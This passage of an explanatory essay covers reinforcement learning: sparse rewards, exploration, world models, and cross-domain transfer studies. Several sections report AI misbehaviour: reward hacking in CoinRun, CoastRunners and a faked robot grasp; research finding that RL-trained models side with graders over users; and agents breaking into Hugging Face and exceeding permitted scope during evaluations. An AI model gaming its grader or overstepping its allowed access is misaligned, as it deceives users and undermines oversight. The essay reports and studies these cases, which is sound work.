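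Learning by prediction provides far more information than learning from reward. In 2016 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning was the bulk, supervised learning the icing and RL the cherry on top (Synced, 2019). His reasoning, also reported by Synced, was that a given number of examples can train a larger machine when the machine has more information to predict. An RL agent predicts only a value, whereas a machine that learns without labels or rewards can get millions of bits from one example. A single video frame of 256 by 256 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, contains about 1.6 million bits. Most of the frame is predictable from the one before, so the new information is much less than that, but still likely far more than one bit.

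*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) makes the comparison for language models, which read and write text as tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from seeing the next token. It learns less as its predictions improve, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, or about 2,100 bits for a 700-token page.

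In RL, a language model may write over 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer is graded right or wrong, or a million on tasks that take a person an hour or two. That grade provides less than one bit of information for the model to learn from.

John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines reached a similar conclusion in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) by looking at how the training works. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which make an attempt more likely if it scored above average and less likely if it scored below. The reward sets only the size and direction of the changes to the model's connections, while what the model wrote determines which connections change. Each attempt therefore adds a single number's worth of information about what the task rewards.

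In one of their experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, so the whole training run provided at most 320,000 bits of information. They estimate that ordinary text contains about one bit per token, which is lower than Ord's figure. Even by that estimate, the run provided no more information than two or three novels.

If RL teaches a model so little, a small add-on should be able to hold what it learns. Thinking Machines froze the 8 billion parameters of a Llama model and used RL to train an add-on with only 3 million. This reached the same peak accuracy as training the whole model. The result fits the estimate, but it shows only that what the model learned takes up little space.

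### Ways to get more from each attempt

The one-bit limit applies to a particular use of reward, and a value function can help an agent get around it. Suppose an agent moves from a position it values at 0.2 to one it values at 0.6, then makes a mistake and fails. With γ = 1, the good move still produces a reward prediction error of 0 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat it even though the attempt failed. But the agent could value those positions only because of earlier successes. An agent that has never succeeded values every position at zero, so the error is also zero.

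Thinking Machines also point out that an agent with a world model may get much more information from each attempt, because it learns to predict everything it observes. But that information comes from prediction, so it would be odd to credit reward with it.

Another remedy is to give rewards more often. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary RL to learning chess without a coach, where you find out that you lost but not which move caused the loss. In on-policy distillation, a stronger model scores every token the student model writes. The Qwen3 team tried both methods on a small model. RL brought its score on a set of competition maths problems to 67.6 per cent after 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation brought it to 74.4 per cent after 1,800.

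This shows that frequent feedback can make learning much more efficient, but the feedback has to come from a teacher that can already do the task, so it doesn't explain how the first teacher learned. For this reason, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, recommend using sparse rewards where they are most useful, on a model that can discover better behaviour, and then using that model's dense feedback to teach the behaviour to a smaller one.

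A defender of RL can also question whether counting bits is the right test. Ord warns that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that much of the text on the internet is worth very little. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that RL can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten training steps, which would be far too few if only the number of bits mattered. It proposes that every bit of reward concerns success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text does not. As evidence, it points out that training a model to predict its own successful attempts, token by token, works less well than RL, although it provides far more bits.

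I find this persuasive for pretrained models, and the essay limits its claim to them. A few bits of well-targeted information are enough when a model can almost do the task already, but not when it has to learn a language from nothing. The essay explains in the same way why agents once needed millions of hours of play to learn simple Atari games. A person can learn one in minutes because they can already see and know how to act in the world.

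How much the shortage matters in practice also depends on the cost of computing, since an inefficient method can still be affordable. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated that developers must increase the computing used for RL 10,000-fold to match the improvement from letting the model use 100 times as much computing when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that there is little data on how RL scales, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

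### Finding the first success

Even an informative reward doesn't help an agent that never earns it. If a box opens only after ten moves in the right order, with four possible moves each time, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, and only one opens the box. An agent that moves at random will need about a million attempts on average, or over ten million moves, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it will still have failed after that many attempts. Adding one more move to the sequence would quadruple the average number of attempts.

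Before the first success, the agent learns nothing from reward. Every attempt scores zero, so none is better than average, and the agent is no more likely to open the box on attempt 500,000 than on its first. By the entropy formula, each attempt provides about 0.00002 bits of information.

Some knowledge of the task greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. If the agent earned a point for each correct move and could carry on from there, it would need about four guesses per move, or 40 in total, but the designer would have to know the sequence already. An agent that had learned enough elsewhere to choose the right move 80 per cent of the time would open the box in 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107 of its attempts, about one in nine, and each attempt would provide 0.49 bits. Pretraining gave Karpathy's web-page agents a similar advantage.

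Real bodies have far more possible actions to search through than this box does. Dupoux and colleagues note that the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of ways a body can move, which is roughly 200 to 300 in robotics and animation. If each of 200 joints could move only up or down, there would be about 10⁶⁰ combinations at every step. They suggest that infants start with fewer movements to try because their muscles at first work together in groups. Learning by observation could reduce the search further by showing the learner which differences between situations matter.

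A small early reward can also hinder learning. The agent from the first section that picks up a coin on its first step may never discover the chest. An RL agent's actions determine the experience it learns from, so a poor policy produces poor experience, which can keep the policy from improving.

The box is close to a worst case, though. Most tasks have more than one solution, and some provide rewards from the start. When a program plays a board game against a copy of itself, one side usually wins, so it gets useful feedback from its first games. It also keeps winning about half its games as it improves, and a win-or-lose reward provides the most information at that rate. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go from scratch this way. A child learning to tie shoelaces has no opponent, and for tasks like that the usual proposal is to reward the agent for curiosity,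 which is no longer explicit reward.

### What the agent has no reason to learn

Suppose a house has an unlocked red door and a locked blue one, and the key to the blue door is in either the left or the right drawer of a desk. An agent rewarded only for reaching the red door doesn't need to know where the key is, because the same moves earn the same rewards whichever drawer holds the key. It can treat the two situations as one, which halves the number it has to learn about.

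Now the designers reward the agent for opening the blue door. Its representation, the internal summary of what it has seen, may no longer distinguish between the two situations. If so, it has to act the same way in both, and it will go to the wrong drawer first half the time, however much it practises. It can do better only by changing its representation, which means learning again what to notice.

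*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a simulation of this problem. An agent learned to open a combination lock with three dials and 125 possible settings, where the right-hand dial didn't affect the reward. A representation that predicted only rewards could leave out that dial, reducing the 125 settings to 25. This made the agent learn much faster on a second lock where the dial still didn't matter. But the agent couldn't use the representation on a lock where the dial did matter without changing it.

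A representation that predicted only the value of each setting carried over even less well. It was so specific to the original lock and the best way of opening it that it could make learning a new lock harder, and might have prevented the agent from finding the best solution.

Researchers often discard information like this on purpose. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, give the example of a self-driving car, which has to keep track of traffic lights but not of the leaves on nearby trees. Many world models learn by reconstructing the whole image, so their training gives the leaves as much weight as the lights. The researchers instead trained a model to predict only rewards and its own next internal state. It earned the highest average return on a set of simulated control tasks with distracting backgrounds. But a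 representation that omits the leaves would be poor preparation for a later task that depends on them, such as inspecting trees.

Even a world model can therefore be narrow. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes a principle called value equivalence, which requires a model to match the world only well enough to give the right values for a chosen set of policies. A model of the house could meet that standard for the red door and still have the key in the wrong place.

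Reward does not necessarily make an agent forget. In the method that Freed and colleagues use, keeping extra information does not reduce the reward, and the pressure to discard it comes from a deliberate limit on how much the representation can hold. A large network might well keep the position of the key by accident, but reward alone does not favor keeping it. The mice that ran past textured walls without water, by contrast, had learned to tell the walls apart before this was useful to them.

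### Competence at many goals requires a world model

The agent in the house had only one goal, so the problem may be the narrow task and not the reward. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supports this idea with a proof that an agent competent at enough goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its training method.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

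- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe them fully.
- The chance that an action leads from one state to another doesn't change over time.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions to choose from.
- Someone gives the agent a goal, and it always acts the same way given the same goal and history.
- Goals can consist of up to n steps in sequence, where n is more than 1, and can offer a choice between sequences. For every such goal, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

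The agent's choices then reveal an estimate of every transition probability P, the chance that a particular action in one state leads to another. The error of that estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a probability of 0.7 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 when n is 11 and at most 0.07 when n is 101. An agent that can pursue longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model.

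The proof works by giving the agent choices whose best option depends on the probability. Suppose a lever opens a hatch 70 per cent of the time. The agent has to pull it ten times, and its first action commits it to aiming for either at most k openings or more than k. When k is 6, the better choice is "more than 6", which has a 65 per cent chance of success. When k is 7, it is "at most 7", with a 62 per cent chance. An agent that chooses well therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" as k goes from 6 to 7, so an observer can infer from its choices that the probability is about 0.7, even if the agent was never rewarded for knowing that number.

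The proof requires only a small selection of the possible goals, so an agent might learn a complete model from a fairly modest set of tasks. But those goals must involve more than the next step, since Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model.

The researchers then tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption, but they could still recover a fairly accurate model from each agent's choices. The agents had learned from records of random behaviour, so the result tests the method but is weak evidence of how well RL would have trained them.

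Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, later extended the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random. The estimates are less precise for partly random agents.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, found a more serious limitation for agents that choose actions using only the current state and the goal. Unless such an agent is perfect, its failure rate will exceed any limit below 100% on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore replaced the guarantee about the whole environment with one about particular transitions. If the agent does well at goals that depend on a transition, its model of that transition must be accurate. An agent may still succeed with a completely wrong model of everything its goals don't depend on, just as the agent in the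 house can reach the red door without knowing about the key.

The theorem weakens premise 3 in one respect, because it shows that learning from reward needn't be narrow if the rewards cover enough goals. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly reports that a representation learned from goals can be sufficient for any task whose reward depends only on the state. But the theorem describes what a general agent must know once it exists. It doesn't show that RL will produce one or how much training that would take, and the agent would still have to find its first success at each kind of goal. Richens and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to build world models explicitly, which fits the weak conclusion better than it fits RL alone.

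### Rewards that nobody can write down

Anyone training an agent on a wide range of goals also has to score how well it meets each one. This is easy when the goal is to reach a certain square on a grid, because a program can check whether the agent is there. It is much harder when the goal is to comfort a friend, tell a good story or keep a house reasonably tidy. In *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) say that designing rewards is usually costly and requires expert knowledge, which they see as an obstacle to training RL agents on the scale that unlabelled text and images allow.

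Designers therefore reward a measurable stand-in for what they want. Suppose they want a program to teach children fractions. They can't measure understanding directly, so they reward the program for each question a child answers correctly. An hour of good teaching might produce 12 correct answers, while an hour of very easy questions might produce 40, so the program learns to ask easy questions. If the designers then count only difficult questions, good teaching might score 6, while giving hints that reveal the answer might score 25. Correct answers worked as a measure of human teachers because few teachers were trying to maximise them. An RL agent is trained to maximise its reward, and the better it gets at this, the more likely it is to find ways to score well without teaching well.

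In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared, and it never finished the race. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

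Designers can have a system learn a reward from people's judgements instead of writing one themselves. This is probably the best answer to the problem of writing rewards. In 2017 Paul Christiano and his colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was closer to what they wanted. They trained a model to predict the answers and used its predictions as the reward. About 900 well-chosen comparisons, or 900 bits of feedback, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define.

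But a learned reward is still a stand-in for the intended goal. In the same project, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. According to Thinking Machines, feedback from a teacher model is harder to exploit, because a good score always means the student is doing something the teacher would likely do. But the student is then limited by what the teacher knows.

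The same difficulty applies to the rewards that evolution may have given infants. If Singh and colleagues are right, a liking for sweetness or novelty is a stand-in for reproductive success, and people often exploit such stand-ins, for example by drinking diet cola. Yet people are still generally intelligent. A badly chosen reward is therefore a serious problem for a designer who wants one particular ability, but an agent trained on imperfect rewards could still become generally intelligent.

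## How far reward-trained agents carry skills to new tasks

Researchers have often measured whether skills learned from reward help an agent with new tasks, but their results seem to conflict, partly because they mean different things by a new task. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with shopping in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. An agent that has learned to shop on Amazon may also manage on eBay, where the pages look different but the job is the same. It would be far more surprising if learning to shop also made the agent better at mathematics, which has different tools, states and goals. They call the eBay test in-domain and the mathematics test cross-domain, and note that much of the published evidence that RL generalises is in-domain.

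### New levels of familiar games

For years, RL agents struggled even with new versions of tasks they had trained on. In 2018 Karl Cobbe and his colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game in which a program can generate as many levels as needed and the agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the far end. Researchers had often tested game agents on the same levels they trained on, which didn't show whether the agents could handle new ones. Cobbe's agents did worse on new levels than on familiar ones even after training on 16,000 levels. Procgen, the team's follow-up with 16 games, gave similar results, and in some games agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before the gap closed.

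An agent that performs well on new levels may still have learned the wrong goal. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and his colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved it. The agents still jumped over obstacles well, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. As with the agent rewarded only for reaching the red door, the training reward didn't teach them to distinguish the two goals, because reaching either one had always earned the same reward.

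DeepMind's AdA (adaptive agent, 2023) was much more flexible. It learned in a simulated three-dimensional world whose designers could vary the layout, the goal and the hidden rules for what happens when objects touch, which allowed around 10⁴⁰ tasks. The agent got several tries at each task and remembered earlier tries, so it earned more reward if it used the first few to find out how things worked. After enough training, it could do this on tasks it had never seen, adapting within minutes, about as fast as human players, without further changes to its network.

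Of the agents in this section, AdA is also the closest to RL alone, because it learned from explicit reward without human data, although an earlier RL agent helped to train it. It is good evidence against the idea that agents trained on reward can only repeat what they have practised. But its test tasks used the same world, body and kinds of object as its training tasks. AdA showed that an agent can adapt to new tasks within the enormous domain its designers had built.

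### Training on one environment and testing on three others

Liu and colleagues ran the cross-domain test on language-model agents, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They trained the model with RL on one of four text-based environments at a time and tested it on the other three. In ALFWorld the agent does household jobs such as taking an apple from a fridge. In WebShop it looks for a product that matches a request, in Sokoban it pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck, and in SciWorld it carries out experiments in a simulated laboratory.

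They couldn't start with all four, because the model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld. Twenty steps of RL raised its success rate in WebShop to 34.4 per cent, but in SciWorld the rate stayed near zero even after extensive RL. The researchers then trained the model to imitate expert demonstrations of the laboratory tasks, mixed with its own attempts at the household and shopping ones. This raised the SciWorld rate to 18 per cent, and RL then raised it to 38.2. The demonstrations had to come first because, as with the box that opens only after ten correct moves, the model succeeded too rarely to learn from reward alone.

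These are the success rates, in per cent, for the model that had seen the demonstrations. Bold figures are for the environment it then trained on.

| RL training on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
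| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

RL raised the score by 36 points on average in the environment the model practised and lowered it by about 4 points in the others. All 12 of the scores on unpractised environments fell, so the model lost some of the ability it already had. Without the demonstrations, some of the losses were larger. After RL on ALFWorld, for example, success in WebShop fell from 34.4 to 15.2 per cent, which undid more than half of what the model had recently learned through those twenty steps of RL.

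The demonstrations protected the abilities they covered, but not others. They didn't include Sokoban, and after training on WebShop, the model that had been trained on the demonstrations scored 9.0 per cent on Sokoban, compared with 12.8 per cent for the model that hadn't.

The average drop in scores elsewhere also varied with the training environment, from about 2 points after SciWorld to nearly 7 after ALFWorld. SciWorld scores fell further after training in ALFWorld than after training in Sokoban, a box-pushing game, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving around rooms and handling objects. Liu and colleagues found that the results fitted better with how much information the agent had to read at each step and how much planning a task took. The agent read an average of 3,114 characters per step in Sokoban and 1,572 in ALFWorld. They estimated planning from the number of steps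 in an attempt.

The size of the training gain doesn't seem to explain why the model trained on ALFWorld forgot more, although ALFWorld also produced the biggest gain. When the researchers trained a model for twice as long on Sokoban, its gain there rose to 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's 60.6. That model still did better in WebShop than the one trained on ALFWorld (36.9 per cent against 30.5) and about as well in SciWorld. But four environments are too few to establish which properties matter, and the researchers call this part of their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

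The researchers tested the effect of the amount of information directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to half of the training attempts. This improved most of the scores on unpractised environments. After training on WebShop with the extra details, the model scored 25.8 per cent in ALFWorld, compared with 17.0 without them and 21.9 before RL. Training on shopping tasks had therefore made the model slightly better at household tasks, which is real cross-domain transfer. This was the only one of nine such scores to end above its pre-RL level. The others fell by less than they had without the extra details, or by about as much.

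Reasoning in words before acting made a bigger difference. Without it, the model trained on ALFWorld scored 1.0 per cent in WebShop instead of 30.5. In ALFWorld itself, the model that hadn't seen the demonstrations did slightly better without reasoning, 77 per cent against 73. A direct habit can be enough for a familiar task, as it was for the rats in behaviourist theory, but it is of little use in a different environment. Liu and colleagues think that spelling out its reasoning makes the model less likely to rely on shallow tricks.

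### From conversation to mathematics, and back

Any narrow training can make a neural network forget, so falling scores on other tasks don't show that reward is to blame. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Maggie Huan and others, which found that RL on tasks that take a single answer preserved general ability better than supervised training did.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide a more detailed comparison in *Where and What to Reward*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts that were either all mathematics or all conversation. For mathematics, a program checked whether the final answer was right. Conversation prompts have no right answer, so a reward model trained on people's preferences between responses scored the whole reply. Two other versions learned by imitation instead, one from 5,000 worked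 mathematics solutions and the other from 5,000 conversations.

The table gives percentage scores on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and two conversation tests, in which another language model compares the replies with those of a reference model.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
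| Imitation, mathematics | 65.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 | 25.5 |
| Imitation, conversation | 46.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 | 12.6 |
| RL, mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| RL, conversation | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

RL on conversation raised mathematics scores almost as much as RL on mathematics did. Both raised programming scores by about 24 points, although the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming. RL on mathematics transferred less well to conversation, giving less than half the improvement on AlpacaEval 2 that RL on conversation gave. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as a second judge, both models scored much lower, but their ranking was the same.

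Imitation did far worse on nearly every measure, the opposite of what premise 3 predicts. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the model that copied mathematics solutions got worse even at mathematics. Those solutions may have been a poor fit for the model, and better examples might have produced better transfer. The result still makes it hard to argue that reward makes learning narrow.

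It is less clear what the model learned. It never practised mathematics in training, so it probably improved by making better use of what it absorbed in pretraining rather than by learning new mathematics. About 1,000 conversation prompts were enough to raise its mathematics score to 76.4 and its programming score to 83.5, which also suggests that it was drawing on existing knowledge. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6 to 20.0 per cent, so the improvement wasn't only in how the model presented its answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have picked up something about correct reasoning from people's preferences, in which case part of what transferred came from the people who supplied those preferences.

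The models' different starting points may also explain why this study found gains where Liu and colleagues found losses. Qwen3-4B-Base had only been pretrained, so almost any sensible post-training might teach it to use its knowledge better. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been post-trained, so further practice in one environment could add less and disrupt more of what it had learned. The tasks also differ in that a shopping trip takes many steps, while a mathematics problem takes one answer. Neither study tested these explanations directly.

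### Office work that helped with software

Surge AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, used a much broader set of long tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, files and web browsers. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. None of the tasks involved software engineering.

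The base model finished too few tasks for a pass-or-fail reward to work. Given four attempts at each task, it passed only 16.8 per cent of the tasks at least once. The researchers first trained it on 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, then used RL with partial credit for each requirement met. They also gave a small reward for effort, such as using several tools, to attempts that would otherwise have scored badly. They dropped an earlier version that rewarded the beginnings of attempts, because the model learned to produce good beginnings instead of finishing the task.

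On 40 similar tasks that the researchers had kept back, the success rate rose from 10.0 to 27.5 per cent. They also tried five benchmarks built by other people:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Helping a customer while using tools | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions | 55.7 | 59.2 |
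| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing problems in large programs | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Difficult work at a command line | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The average gain outside the training tasks was 5.4 points, about a third of the gain on the similar tasks. Toolathlon isn't very distant from the training tasks, which reused some of its tools. The gains on the two software benchmarks are more impressive, and records of the model's attempts suggest how office work could have helped. It ran a formal test in 73.3 per cent of its attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, up from 37.5 per cent before training. It also added an average of 112 lines of code instead of 416, and looked up the same information less often.

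Checking the result before declaring a job finished is useful in both spreadsheet work and programming. On one Toolathlon task, the untrained model calculated a shop's conversion rate by dividing clicks by store views, and did not correct the resulting rates above 100 per cent. The trained model used the data to determine which event came first, and divided store views by clicks. General habits like this are closer to what people mean by intelligence than knowledge of particular tools is.

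Mehta and colleagues tested only the model that had gone through both stages, so it is unknown how much RL contributed. The stronger model's demonstrations could have taught most of the good habits. They also ran the whole procedure only once. When they continued RL for a second and third pass through the same 363 tasks, performance got worse, and they suspect that new tasks would have helped more than extra practice. Game agents that trained on too few levels had the same problem.

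### Games without instructions

In all these studies somebody tells the agent what to do. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a set of games without instructions, so an agent starts much as a toddler does with a new toy. Each game is played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to find out what these actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They assume only the kind of knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants, such as that objects persist and can block one another.

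The designers tried to make every game new. They wrote programs that solve the games, and treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both with less than half the code of two separate solutions. Every level after the first had to remain unsolved after a million steps of random play. Ten people tried each game without training, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it.

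The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because the aim is to measure how efficiently it learns:

level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the AI took)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 per cent for that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth 6.7 per cent of the total.

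When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored 0.2 and xAI's Grok-4.20 scored 0.1. To score so low, the models must have failed most of the first levels or completed them very slowly. A critic of RL could reasonably have cited these scores as proof that the systems, despite their training, couldn't learn an unfamiliar game that an untrained person finishes in minutes.

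That argument lasted about six months. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It scored 100 per cent on the adapted setup. By then ARC Prize also listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent.

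The two setups differ in what the model can remember. On the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes after each move. The adapted one also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that these two changes tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither change gives the model any information about the games. Human players also remember their recent thoughts, so the adapted setup seems a fair comparison with people. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future general intelligence should manage with the standard setup, and now reports scores for both.

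GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. On the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. In its notes on the standard setup, it invented a compact notation for where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. It had built a world model of the game during play, without further training of its network.

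According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model combines work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". It worked out games it had no instructions for, which refutes the claim that systems trained partly with RL can't handle novelty. Whatever RL contributed, it didn't prevent this. The result is also hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Sutton's remark that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere".

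Arguably, the format was no longer new by September, because developers had had half a year to generate thousands of similar games and train on them. ARC-AGI-3's designers believe that something like this happened with their two earlier benchmarks. They had noticed Gemini 3 using the correct colour code for ARC puzzles although nobody had mentioned ARC or given it the code. To guard against this, they test models on private games that they deliberately made unlike the public ones. Practice on similar games may still have helped. If so, the models' achievement is more like AdA's, which was also adaptability within a very large family of tasks.

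ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but not proof of general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have definite endings. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the leading AI companies, was also impressed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he welcomed the symbolic world models he had campaigned for. But he said nobody knew how robust the ability was, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

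As with other pretrained models, we can infer very little about RL alone from Astra's scores, because no one has published results for Astra without its RL, or for an agent with the RL but not the pretraining. An agent that starts from scratch could hardly learn these games during the test, because random play doesn't get past the first level or so and the official test stops the agent after five times as many actions as a human takes. Such an agent would have to learn how to explore from other games beforehand, as AdA did.

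The open competition that ARC Prize runs alongside the benchmark shows a little more about how such agents are built, because entrants describe their systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open pretrained model. The system tests its guesses about a game in short bursts of actions and records confirmed rules in files. It was not trained on the test games and had no learned policy for exploring, and it scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard. One of the selected entries switched after six hours to weights trained with further RL. Frieder credits the result to many choices in combination. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competition's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent.

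### Learning to seek reward

Transfer studies usually test whether an agent's skills carry over to new tasks, but its goals can carry over too. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had learned to reach the end of the level. Language models train on thousands of tasks that have few goals in common, but something grades every attempt. A model could therefore learn the very general goal of finding out what the grader rewards and supplying it.

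Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single RL run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. As an invented example, a model might learn that graders prefer short answers and users prefer long ones. If it then writes short answers, it is following the grader's preference. The later versions followed the grader's preference more often than the earlier ones.

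The method is clever because it separates pleasing the grader from helping the user. In most training tasks the same answer does both, so good answers alone can't show which one the model was aiming for. The preferences were also new to the model, so it couldn't have practised satisfying them during RL. The tendency to side with the grader therefore carried over, rather than any particular habit. However, the evidence comes from one training run and from a model that hadn't received the training meant to prevent such behaviour.

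In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for how traits spread during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. To see roughly why this is plausible, suppose a model learns from 1,000 successful attempts. If they all come from one game, a trick specific to that game and the general strategy of working out what earns points can both contribute to every success. If they are spread evenly across 100 games, each game's trick can contribute to only 10 successes, while the general strategy can still contribute to all 1,000.

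The same reasoning applies to useful general strategies, such as checking one's work or exploring before acting, which may be why variety helped the Procgen agents and AdA. But a designer who adds variety to produce broader skills may also produce a stronger tendency to seek reward. This tendency is somewhat useful for general intelligence as defined here, because an agent that is good at guessing what will count as success has an advantage in a game with no instructions. However, the tendency is a poor guide when the grader's standards differ from what people want, as they did for the boat that circled in the lagoon.

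In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. OpenAI later built an evaluation based on the incident, in which a model gets a difficult or impossible task and is checked for exceeding its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Since Astra's training also included RL, training on reward doesn't inevitably produce such behaviour, though a single evaluation can't show that the underlying tendency has gone.

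## Rewards that an agent generates for itself

Researchers have proposed many formulas by which an agent can reward itself, as the simulated bird did for actions it had neglected. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give the usual way of combining such a reward with one from outside:

total reward = explicit reward + β × intrinsic reward

The number β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward. Researchers can leave out the explicit reward, which makes the agent more like an infant playing alone.

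### Rewards for novelty and surprise

The simplest formula rewards an agent for visiting rare states:

reward = 1/√n

An agent can give itself a reward of 1/√n each time it enters a state, where n is the number of times it has visited that state. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. This works in a maze with a few dozen squares. In a video game, almost every screen differs from every earlier one by at least a few pixels, so n is nearly always 1. The agent therefore can't tell a new room from a slightly different view of an old one.

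An agent with a world model can use its prediction error instead:

reward = (what happened − what the world model predicted)²

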